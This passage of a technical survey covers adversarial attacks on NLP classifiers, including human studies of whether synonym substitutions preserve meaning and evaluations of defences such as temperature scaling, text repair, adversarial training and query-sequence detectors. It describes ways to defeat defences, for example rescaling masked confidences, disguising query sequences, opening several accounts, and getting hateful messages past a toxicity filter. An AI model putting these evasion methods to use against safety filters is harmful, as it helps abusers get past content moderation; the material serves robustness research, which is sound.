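Meaning can drift in small steps. "Decent" is close to "good" and "passable" is close to "decent", but a critic who calls a film passable is hardly praising it. Published attacks also cause larger changes in meaning when they pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives an example of how "I highly recommend it" can become "I highly urge it".

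Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS had made from AG News stories. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the story, and 75.4% were synonyms of it in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. Other sources of candidate replacements contained hardly any synonyms. Among 30 candidates for a word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense when the candidates came from the embedding space that TextFooler uses, and 0.08 when they came from BERT's guesses for a masked word.

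These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Software assigned each word's sense and could get it wrong, and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement. "I highly endorse it" would count as a failure, although it means nearly the same as the original.

Attacks use embedding similarity to filter out bad replacements, but one wrong word may barely change the embedding of a long text. As a simplification, suppose a text's embedding is the sum of its words' embeddings, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Replacing one of n words with an unrelated word leaves n − 1 terms in common, so the cosine similarity between the two texts is (n − 1)/n. That is 0.9 for the ten-word film review and 0.98 for a 50-word text. Real encoders also take context into account, but they have a similar weakness in practice.

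In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to judge individual replacements in context. BAE required a much higher sentence similarity than BERT-Attack, yet the workers accepted only 3% of its replacements, compared with 7% of BERT-Attack's. Across all the attacks, replacements with higher similarity scores were more likely to be acceptable, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same.

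### What readers make of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved a text's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed a minimum average of 4. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People could tell TextFooler's film-review sentences from unaltered ones 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

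The researchers then used human ratings to set stricter constraints. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. They kept the same search method and targeted BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, strict constraints | Success rate, original constraints | Success rate, strict constraints |
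|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The minimum word similarity made the most difference. Removing it raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. Under the same strict constraints, the genetic search used about 160 times as many queries and still succeeded on only 12.0% of the MR sentences, so a weak search doesn't explain the low rates. However, Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements below these similarity limits, so the strict constraints also exclude some genuine adversarial examples.

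Hauser and colleagues reached a harsher verdict. Their workers rated 100 replacements in context from each of four attacks, on a seven-point scale where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, compared with 13% for PWWS. Most attacks change several words, so the researchers estimated the share of texts in which every replacement is acceptable:

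share of valid texts ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. With q = 0.24, a text with two replacements has a 6% chance of being valid, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. The estimates came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

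Nobody counted those texts directly, and the formula treats replacements as independent. If acceptable replacements tend to occur in the same texts, the true share is higher, and could be as high as 24% with two replacements per text. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true share is lower, because readers become less willing to accept a text as the number of changes grows.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge texts from nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants saw altered and original texts in a mixed order, labelled each one, and said whether a computer had altered it. They correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals.

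| Attack | Correct label from people | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov (greedy) | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA (a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
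| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

BAE and CLARE take their new words from a language model. Their texts seemed less suspicious to people than most, but people labelled them little more accurately than chance. Changing more words made texts more suspicious and less clear but had no measurable effect on how often people chose the correct label. The study covered only sentiment classification, with texts of up to 50 words.

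The two studies' results for TextFooler differ widely. According to Hauser and colleagues, about 4% of its texts are valid, while people in the later study gave the correct label to 85.9% of them. Much of the gap arises because the first study tested whether the texts kept their meaning and the second tested whether they kept their label. Replacing "superb" with "decent" changes the meaning by weakening the praise, but the review is still positive. An attack's success rate depends on the label, so the label test is the relevant one for correcting that rate. The meaning test is relevant to claims that the attack produces paraphrases.

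### How many examples Adversarial GLUE rejected

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used people to filter adversarial examples for a benchmark based on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They kept only examples that fooled all three models they attacked, and discarded word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. Five trained workers then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

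According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. But most of that 90% failed the automatic checks, so annotators never saw them. On SST-2, the automatic checks removed an average of 77.6% of word-level examples, and annotators removed another 12.0%, which is 53% of those they saw. The next table gives the percentage of the examples they saw that annotators rejected on each task. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. TextBugger made only character edits in this experiment.

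| Task | Average of five word-level attacks | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 53% | 63% | 22% |
| MNLI, inference | 71% | 78% | 35% |
| RTE, inference | 58% | 57% | 26% |
| QNLI, inference | 70% | 75% | 54% |
| QQP, similar questions | 68% | 71% | 45% |

The label of a rejected example hasn't necessarily changed. In about two-thirds of the rejections on SST-2, fewer than four workers agreed on any label. The same rule would also reject some unaltered sentences. Individual workers were 89.2% accurate on those, so if their errors were independent, the rule would reject about 9% of them.

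TextFooler's 63% on SST-2 is still much worse than the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues would suggest. This may be partly because the examples had to fool three models. If an edit really changes a text's correct label, every good model should change its answer, so keeping only the examples that transfer can raise the proportion that are invalid.

### Correcting a success rate

As with TextGrad, an attack's success rate can be corrected by multiplying it by the share of its successful texts that keep their label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues report both numbers for five label-only attacks on BERT. For each attack, ten volunteers labelled the altered versions of 50 MR sentences and 50 IMDB reviews. The five attacks shared a random start and had the same success rate before correction, 93.57% on MR and 88.81% on IMDB.

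| Attack | MR, volunteers chose the original label | MR, corrected success | IMDB, volunteers chose the original label | IMDB, corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 62.8% | 58.8% | 64.4% | 57.2% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 61.8% | 88.6% | 78.7% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 63.2% | 86.9% | 77.2% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 61.0% | 88.3% | 78.4% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 65.9% | 90.6% | 80.5% |

For LBA on MR, multiplying the reported 93.57% by 0.704 gives roughly 66%. This is much lower, but BERT still gets about two-thirds of the attacked sentences wrong.

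The correction blames every disagreement on the attack, although people also mislabel unaltered texts. Guo, Zhong and colleagues don't report how often their volunteers did so. In a two-class task, let h be people's accuracy on any text, v the share of altered texts that really keep their label, and a the observed agreement with the original label. People agree with it when they read an unchanged label correctly or a changed one incorrectly, so

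a = v × h + (1 − v)(1 − h), which gives v = (a + h − 1)/(2h − 1).

With the 88.78% that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured on their own unaltered texts as the baseline, v for LBA on MR rises from 0.704 to 0.76, and the corrected success rate rises to about 71%. On IMDB, the volunteers' 90.6% is above that baseline, so LBA may have changed the correct label of very few texts there. These estimates are rough because the baseline comes from different people reading different texts. The formula also assumes that every altered text has one correct label, but some become ambiguous.

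The sample is also only 50 texts, so the margin of error on the 70.4% could be as much as 13 percentage points either way, more than the differences between the attacks on MR. Because the 70.4% is an average, it could mean that everyone agreed on 70% of the texts or that volunteers split on nearly all of them.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, this time with the original texts as a baseline. On MR, it gave the correct label to 91.5% of the originals but only 66.2% of LBA's altered texts. On IMDB, the share fell from 93.3% to 91.9%. This supports the volunteers' result that longer reviews keep their labels better, perhaps because LBA changed about 4% of their words, compared with 12% or more in MR sentences. But an altered text that fools BERT may also fool GPT-4o, so a wrong answer from the judge may not mean that the label has changed.

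### When a language model rewrites the text

Attacks that reword whole sentences can avoid clumsy synonyms, but they depend on a language model to preserve the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written before ChatGPT. They asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise the essays under several instructions. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed one student's statement that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A model judging the writer's view of self-driving cars could reasonably answer differently after that edit.

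Even when told to make minimal or grammatical edits, the models moved the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. This is weaker evidence of changed meaning than the example, because style also affects embeddings and nobody labelled the position each essay took before and after the edit. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which could call for changes of substance, but the students had the same feedback and their revisions moved the embeddings less.

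The attack on fact-checkers by Bethany and colleagues, which relied on automatic checks of meaning, faces the same risk.

### Whether the reader may notice

Some researchers reply that an attacker doesn't always need to hide the changes. A spammer, for example, can accept odd spelling as long as customers understand the offer. Yangyi Chen and colleagues question the need for hidden changes in "Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?" (2022). *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses their benchmark, which focuses on security tasks such as detecting spam, disinformation and toxic comments.

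*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats visual and semantic similarity as two kinds of imperceptibility. A spammer needs only semantic similarity, and only enough for readers to understand the offer. The 2019 survey, by contrast, argues that misspellings and grammatical errors make an attack impractical because people and software spot them easily.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also defend the stricter standard, at least for texts that have to persuade someone. A phishing email in strange English may pass the filter but fail to deceive its reader. Suspicion matters a great deal to such an attacker, and people suspected 60.33% of the altered texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. A spammer might not care about suspicion but would still care about clarity, which participants rated at 2.60 out of 4 for altered texts and 3.44 for originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ask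 researchers to state which system an attack targets and choose the criteria to match.

An altered hateful message only needs to remain understandable to its readers. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used hateful messages to attack Google's Perspective filter. DeepWordBug, which only edits characters, got 79.2% of them past the filter, and TextFooler got 91.7%. On an automatic measure of sentence similarity, DeepWordBug's texts scored 0.81 and TextFooler's scored 0.88. That ranking may be a poor guide to what readers understand, since they can often recognise a misspelled word that an encoder cannot.

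Character edits tend to preserve meaning better than synonym substitutions. In the Adversarial GLUE experiment, people rejected far fewer of TextBugger's misspellings than of TextFooler's synonyms on every task. They agreed on a different label for only 4% of the misspelled SST-2 sentences they saw, compared with 21% of TextFooler's. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip, people sorted misspelled news stories almost as accurately as the originals. But people still rejected misspellings at high rates on QNLI and QQP, which shows that misspellings can cause trouble when an answer depends on precise wording. A spellchecker can also undo many of them.

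Some synonym attacks also pass strict checks. In one that met the constraints Morris and colleagues set from human ratings, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's rating from negative, which was correct, to positive. The altered sentence is still clearly negative about the film. Models also did badly on Adversarial GLUE, from which people had removed doubtful examples. ELECTRA, which Wang and colleagues did not use to create the examples, scored 93.16 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 41.69 on the adversarial version, although that version also included human-written examples and sentences with distracting text added.

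### When a small edit changes the correct answer

A model can also make the opposite error and keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. If "dreadful" replaces "superb" in the film review, a classifier that still answers "positive" is wrong, but the usual attacks would not detect the error. The table shows the four possible outcomes for a two-class model that labelled the original text correctly.

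| | Correct label stays the same | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model keeps its label** | correct | error that attacks miss |
| **Model changes its label** | adversarial example | correct, but a careless count scores it as a successful attack |

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests for errors that attacks miss. A contrast set is a small group of texts that are close to an original text but usually have a different correct label. Experts on the dataset write the edits by hand, without checking each one against a model, so that the set doesn't merely reflect one model's weaknesses. For many datasets, one person can produce about 1,000 examples in roughly a week.

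One sentence describes how Colonel Collins, an astronaut, followed a normal progression "once" NASA had picked her. Changing that word to "before" reverses the order of the two events. In a film review, the experts changed "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones and a failed connection with the audience to a deep one, so the correct label changed from negative to positive.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models performed up to 25% worse on them than on the original test sets. They propose a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if f(x′) = y′ for every text x′ in it, where y′ is that text's correct label. Scores on this measure fall quickly as sets grow. A model with an independent 90% chance of labeling each text correctly would get every text right in only 66% of sets of four. A low score shows that a model fails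 near the chosen texts, but even a perfect score doesn't prove it is reliable there, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

Contrast sets matter for judging attacks because a model can resist attacks by ignoring words that should affect its output. A classifier that labels every review positive never changes its answer, so every attack on it fails. Its 50% accuracy on a balanced test set reveals the problem, but a classifier that ignores only some changes of meaning could score well on both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Loose constraints make this worse, because if an attack may replace "superb" with "dreadful" and the evaluation keeps the label "positive", a model that ignores the change is scored as correct.

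## Defences tested by attack

Some defences withhold the information that guides an attack, while others try to keep the classifier's answers correct even when the attacker has that information. Withholding is easier, but it can leave the classifier vulnerable to every adversarial example that fooled it before. A test with an ordinary attack then can't show whether the classifier has improved or the attack's search for adversarial examples has stopped working.

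### Confidence scores that no longer guide the search

Score-based attacks need confidences that move when the text changes, and a provider can hold them nearly still without retraining the classifier. The classifier's last layer gives each class a number called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits l₁, …, l_C into confidences. Dividing the logits by a temperature T first gives

P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T).

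The usual setting is T = 1. A lower temperature pushes the confidences towards 0 and 1, and a higher one makes them more equal. The largest logit stays the largest either way, so the label never changes. The table shows the confidence in "positive" for the film review at three temperatures.

| Version | T = 1 | T = 0.01 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.91 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| "terrific" for "superb" | 0.68 | 1.000 | 0.502 |
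| "sluggish" for "slow" | 0.79 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| both | 0.43 | 0.000 | 0.499 |

At T = 0.01, the first three confidences differ from 1 by less than 10⁻³², so ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to 1. TextFooler would measure no drop in confidence from either synonym, so it would reject both and fail, even though the two together still change the label. This is gradient masking, which hides changes in confidence scores as well as gradients.

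Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how large the effect can be. They made DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, extremely confident by lowering its temperature, then attacked it on MR film-review sentences. They also found that training can make models this confident by accident. Gradient normalisation, which scales every training update to the same length, left models almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. The adversarial training method DDi-AT includes this step.

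An attacker who sees the logits can undo the masking by dividing them by another temperature. The simplest way to choose this temperature is to find the one at which the confidences best fit the labels on some ordinary labelled texts. The attacker then searches for adversarial texts using the rescaled scores and sends the results to the unmodified classifier. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after rescaling.

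| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, rescaled | PWWS | PWWS, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Same model, temperature lowered | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

Almost all of the apparent gain disappeared. Raising the temperature initially protected the model much less (21.0% under TextFooler), perhaps because a program that reads enough decimals can still rank the edits. Simple rescaling didn't help the attacker against this defence, but searching for the temperature that made an attack most effective brought the figure back down to 17.8%. That search needs many similar queries, which a provider may notice, whereas the simpler method submits only ordinary texts.

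Rescaling requires the logits, or confidences precise enough to recover them. If a provider returns neither, the attacker must use only the labels or rely on transfer. Transfer worked poorly here, as DDi-AT kept 52.5% accuracy on TextFooler examples made for the ordinary model. Label-only attacks are a more serious threat. In tests by Guo, Zhong and colleagues, they turned most of BERT's correct answers into wrong ones.

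Voting also hides scores from the attacker, though less obviously. SAFER classifies many copies of a text with random synonyms substituted, and RanMASK classifies copies with random words masked. Each can combine the results by averaging the copies' logits or by counting their votes for each label. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared these two options on AG News. Under attack by TextFooler, SAFER was 31.8% accurate with averaging and 78.6% with voting, while an undefended BERT was 19.1% accurate. The copies usually vote almost unanimously, so an edit that helps the attacker often leaves the count unchanged. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute voting's higher accuracy to this loss of feedback and advise researchers to average the logits when they want to demonstrate robustness.

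Defences can distort gradients too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences, including an image classifier that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to this classifier's input make its output jump, so the gradient no longer points towards damaging changes. Where one step of a defence has no usable gradient, an attacker can run that step normally on the forward pass and replace it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. If the step cleans the input, the replacement can simply be a function that returns its input unchanged.

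### Repairing the text first

A repair step tries to remove the attacker's edits before the text reaches the classifier. In Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, a small recurrent network takes a possibly misspelled sentence and predicts each intended word. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and counts of the letters between them, regardless of order, so "superb" and "supreb" produce the same input.

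The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the researchers tried three ways of handling words outside it: leaving them unchanged, passing them to a second network with a larger vocabulary, or replacing them with the neutral word "a". They tested each method on BERT with film-review sentences, allowing an attacker to swap, drop, add or mistype one or two letters inside words.

| System | No attack | One edit | Two edits | Words recovered wrongly | Sensitivity |
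|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% | – | – |
| Ordinary spellchecker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% | – |
| Unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 30.3% |
| Second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| Neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% | 11.3% |

The most accurate spelling corrector was not the most robust, and differences in sensitivity help explain why. Pruthi and colleagues measured sensitivity by misspelling one word in every permitted way, then dividing the number of different inputs that reached the classifier by the number of misspellings. When fewer different inputs reach the classifier, an attacker has fewer chances to find one it gets wrong.

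An attacker who knows about the neutral word can exploit it by misspelling "superb" in a way that people can read but the network can't recognise. The classifier would then receive "a" instead, which is almost the same as deleting "superb". Deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence on the film review to 0.38 and changes the label.

The limit of two edits also makes the defence look stronger than it is. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, allowed one typo inside every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 versions. Their search tried only a tiny fraction of these versions, but it still reduced the average accuracy of BERT with the neutral-word repair from 78.2% to 35.3% across six tasks. Their alternative defence gives words that share possible typos the same code, so the classifier receives many different misspellings as the same input. It lowers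 accuracy on unaltered texts by 10.1 points compared with ordinary BERT, partly because the classifier can no longer distinguish some real words.

The same idea can normalise synonyms. If "superb" and "terrific" share a code, swapping them has no effect. But the defender has to guess which words the attacker will treat as synonyms. Li, Xu and colleagues measured how much a correct guess helps three defences that use synonym lists in training or prediction. The table gives accuracy on AG News under attack by TextFooler. Undefended BERT scores 19.1%.

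| Defence | Same list as the attacker | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

More than half of each defence's gain depended on having the attacker's list, even though the two lists overlapped considerably.

Some defences use language models to repair the text. One early method masks some of the words and has a model fill them in. *MaskPure* (2024) chooses the masks at random and reports stronger results than recent defences based on adversarial training. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses a large language model to rewrite the text and reports that accuracy under attack rose by over 65% on average. In *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024), one model cleans the text before another classifies it. DiffuseDef, described in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), instead adds noise to the classifier's internal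 representation, removes it in several steps and averages the results.

Results for any of these repairs depend on whether the attacker works against the classifier alone or the complete system. Edits prepared on the classifier alone were not selected to survive the repair, so they are easier to disrupt. An attacker who queries the complete system will keep the edits that survive. Random masking makes each answer less reliable, but the attacker can repeat queries and average the scores. Tramèr and colleagues similarly averaged gradients to attack ME-Net, an image defence that masks and reconstructs its input. The published style of attack left ME-Net 35% accurate, and averaging over 40 random masks reduced that to 15%. A rewriting model can also do harm without an attacker by changing what the text says.

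### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so it doesn't depend on hiding anything. Ordinary training chooses parameters θ that minimise the average loss J on the training texts. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

minimise over θ the average of max J(f_θ(x′), y) over x′ in S(x).

Finding the inner maximum is itself an attack, and a full word-substitution search for every text at every training step is too slow. One shortcut is to attack a trained model once, add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and train again. This uses real text but covers few of the possible alterations.

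The other shortcut is to search for the worst case among embeddings. With X as the text's embeddings, the inner problem becomes max J(f_θ(X + δ), y) with the length of δ at most ε. Methods such as PGD and FreeLB take a few gradient steps of size α, shortening δ whenever its length exceeds ε. Finding training inputs this way takes little computation, but they generally don't correspond to actual words.

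Li, Xu and colleagues found that this approach worked much better with a larger search radius, ε. Raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased the accuracy of PGD-trained BERT on AG News under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%. They attribute the gain to the larger region exposing the model to more of the changes it will meet in an attack. This is consistent with the fact that real synonyms can lie some distance from the original word. Searching too far reduced accuracy, probably because the perturbed inputs no longer resembled the originals.

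Training on one attack often gives little protection against another. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on DeepWordBug's misspellings and then tested it with three attacks.

| Attack | MR, ordinary | MR, trained on misspellings | Tweets, ordinary | Tweets, trained on misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 37.4% | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 22.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
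| PWWS | 20.4% | 26.1% | 11.8% | 9.3% |

On the tweets, which the model sorted by emotion, the training helped only against the attack it had used. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points on MR and 0.6 on the tweets. Pruthi and colleagues saw a similar failure with misspellings alone. Their adversarially trained BERT did slightly better than the original against one misspelling and worse against two, and they report that it didn't generalise to attacks on new words.

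Some training methods meant as defences make a classifier easier to attack. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tested detectors of machine-written text. The A2T attack succeeded on 45.5% of texts against an undefended detector, but on 54.6% against one trained with TAVAT, which perturbs embeddings. The paper's own adversarial training method reduced the attack's success rate to 5.1%.

### Detecting altered texts and repeated queries

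A provider can also reject suspicious inputs, such as those with unusual spelling or those whose label changes when a few words are masked. An attacker who knows about this check must find text that both fools the classifier and avoids detection.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a detector of adversarial images that used two tests. It rejected an image if random noise changed the prediction too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example took too many steps. The first test catches images near the boundary between two labels, and the second catches those far from it. They made an adversarial image that the classifier was very confident about, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both tests. A text attacker can't adjust words that finely, but can generate many candidates and discard those that the detector rejects.

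Other detectors examine the sequence of queries. TextFooler submits dozens or hundreds of texts that differ by a word or two, which few ordinary users do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this defence for image classifiers. It also introduced "query blinding", which an attacker who knows about the defence can use to disguise the sequence. *MalProtect* (2023), a paper on malware detection, lists further weaknesses in earlier systems, including poor measures of similarity and a dependence on user accounts, which an attacker can exploit by opening several.

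*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also uses changes in confidence from one query to the next. The method detected up to 100% of queries from four image attacks, with false alarms on at most 6% of ordinary queries. The paper also demonstrates an attack on Blacklight, an earlier detector that compares queries using a fast approximation, which can make two similar queries look different.

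Even a 6% false alarm rate may be too high. If the rate is per user and one user in a thousand is an attacker, a provider would flag about 60 honest people for each attacker. The problem may be especially hard for text services, because people revising a draft, like attackers, submit nearly identical texts.

### What the benchmarks compare

Before 2021, papers on defences used different synonym lists, query limits and limits on changed words, so readers couldn't compare their results. Li, Xu and colleagues tested ten existing defences and one of their own under the same rules. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News story or 10% in an IMDB review, and it had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. Each word had up to 50 substitutes, and the query limit was 50 times the number of words. Defenders couldn't use the attacker's synonym list. The table shows selected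 results for BERT, with the randomised defences averaging their logits.

| Defence | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Added adversarial texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
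| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

FreeLB++ is the researchers' own version of FreeLB, with more steps and no limit on the length of δ. It did best overall and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered texts, so greater robustness didn't always mean lower ordinary accuracy. But under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ did worse than both RanMASK and plain FreeLB, so a ranking based on that attack alone would have been misleading.

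In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) extended the comparison to six datasets, including paraphrase detection and common-sense questions, and used whole test sets instead of samples. On SST-2, training with PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training, while training at a high temperature took 1.1 times as long.

High-temperature training also produced the most robust models in nearly all their tests. Under TextFooler on MR, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 9.9% to 47.8%, while PGD lowered it to 5.4%. Raina and colleagues, who had proposed the method, found a real but much smaller improvement. After rescaling the scores to remove any masking, they measured a rise from 18.8% to 26.8% on the same dataset, while ordinary accuracy fell by one point.

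Masking could account for much of the difference. A model that learns with its logits divided by 10 tends to produce larger logits to compensate. If the division stops after training, the confidences become extreme, as they do in the film-review example at a low temperature. Wang and Lin describe no rescaling of the scores during their attacks, so their figures don't show how much of the difference comes from a more robust model and how much from a harder search. Their variant, TTSO++, adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty. With their settings, the temperature on a two-class task can vary only between 10 and 10.5, which seems too little to explain the further gain of one to three points on MR.

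Wang and Lin's results also don't overturn the earlier finding about FreeLB++. They trained PGD and FreeLB with five steps of 0.03 from a starting length of 0.05, so the perturbation δ could never be longer than 0.20. Li, Xu and colleagues got their best AG News results with 30 steps, a version Wang and Lin didn't test.

The attacks have changed less than the defences and models. Wang and Lin used TextFooler and TextBugger because the TextAttack library offered only methods from before 2021. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) keeps the set-up of Li, Xu and colleagues but adds newer models such as Qwen2.5. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its method with eleven other defences for BERT, under TextFooler alone. *S-GBT* (2026) uses the genetic attack, PWWS and particle swarm, which all date from 2020 or earlier.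 It also calculates "accuracy under attack" only over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. In the earlier example of 100 texts, this calculation would give 50% instead of 45%.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and subject only to the stated limits on the attacker. Any attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but that bound can be very loose if the attacker doesn't know the defence. With TextFooler, the bound for DDi-AT was 56.5% before rescaling and 18.4% afterwards.

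The same paper recommends running several attacks and counting an input as correct only if the model withstands all of them. Suppose one attack leaves 45 of 100 texts correctly classified and another leaves 50, but only 30 survive both. The accuracy to report is 30%, not the 45% measured under the stronger attack alone.

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack isn't enough if the attack is badly designed. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had already faced an adaptive attack. In one case, an image classifier had a separate detector for each class, and an input had to pass only the detector for the class that the classifier predicted. The original attack tried to fool all the other classes' detectors at once. Aiming at one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors rejecting 5% of ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude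 only that the published tests had not shown how well the underlying techniques worked, not that the techniques are worthless. *Keep It Real* (2025) likewise argues that researchers often overstate the robustness of image defences when they don't test them with strong, tailored attacks.

For a text classifier, an adaptive test would send every query through the repair step and the detector, rescale extreme confidences, and repeat queries if the defence is random. It would also include synonym lists that the defender did not use and a label-only attack, which does not rely on scores the defence may have masked. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this claim by measuring whether AI systems can break published image defences on their own. If they can, adaptive attacks will take less work for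 both researchers and criminals.

### When a higher cost is enough

A defence that doesn't remove adversarial examples may still make them impractical to find. Li, Xu and colleagues use the number of queries an attack needs as a measure of robustness, and they expect voting to help in practice, though they exclude it from their main comparison. Such a defence is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle if it still works once the attacker knows about it.

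In the IMDB results, TextFooler used 488 queries per review against undefended BERT and succeeded 88.8% of the time, which is about 550 queries per success. Against SAFER, it used 1,702 queries per review and succeeded 57.8% of the time, or about 2,940 per success. SAFER therefore made each success take about five times as many queries. However, it ran the classifier on 16 copies of every review, so the provider's computation per query rose by a larger factor than the attacker's number of queries.

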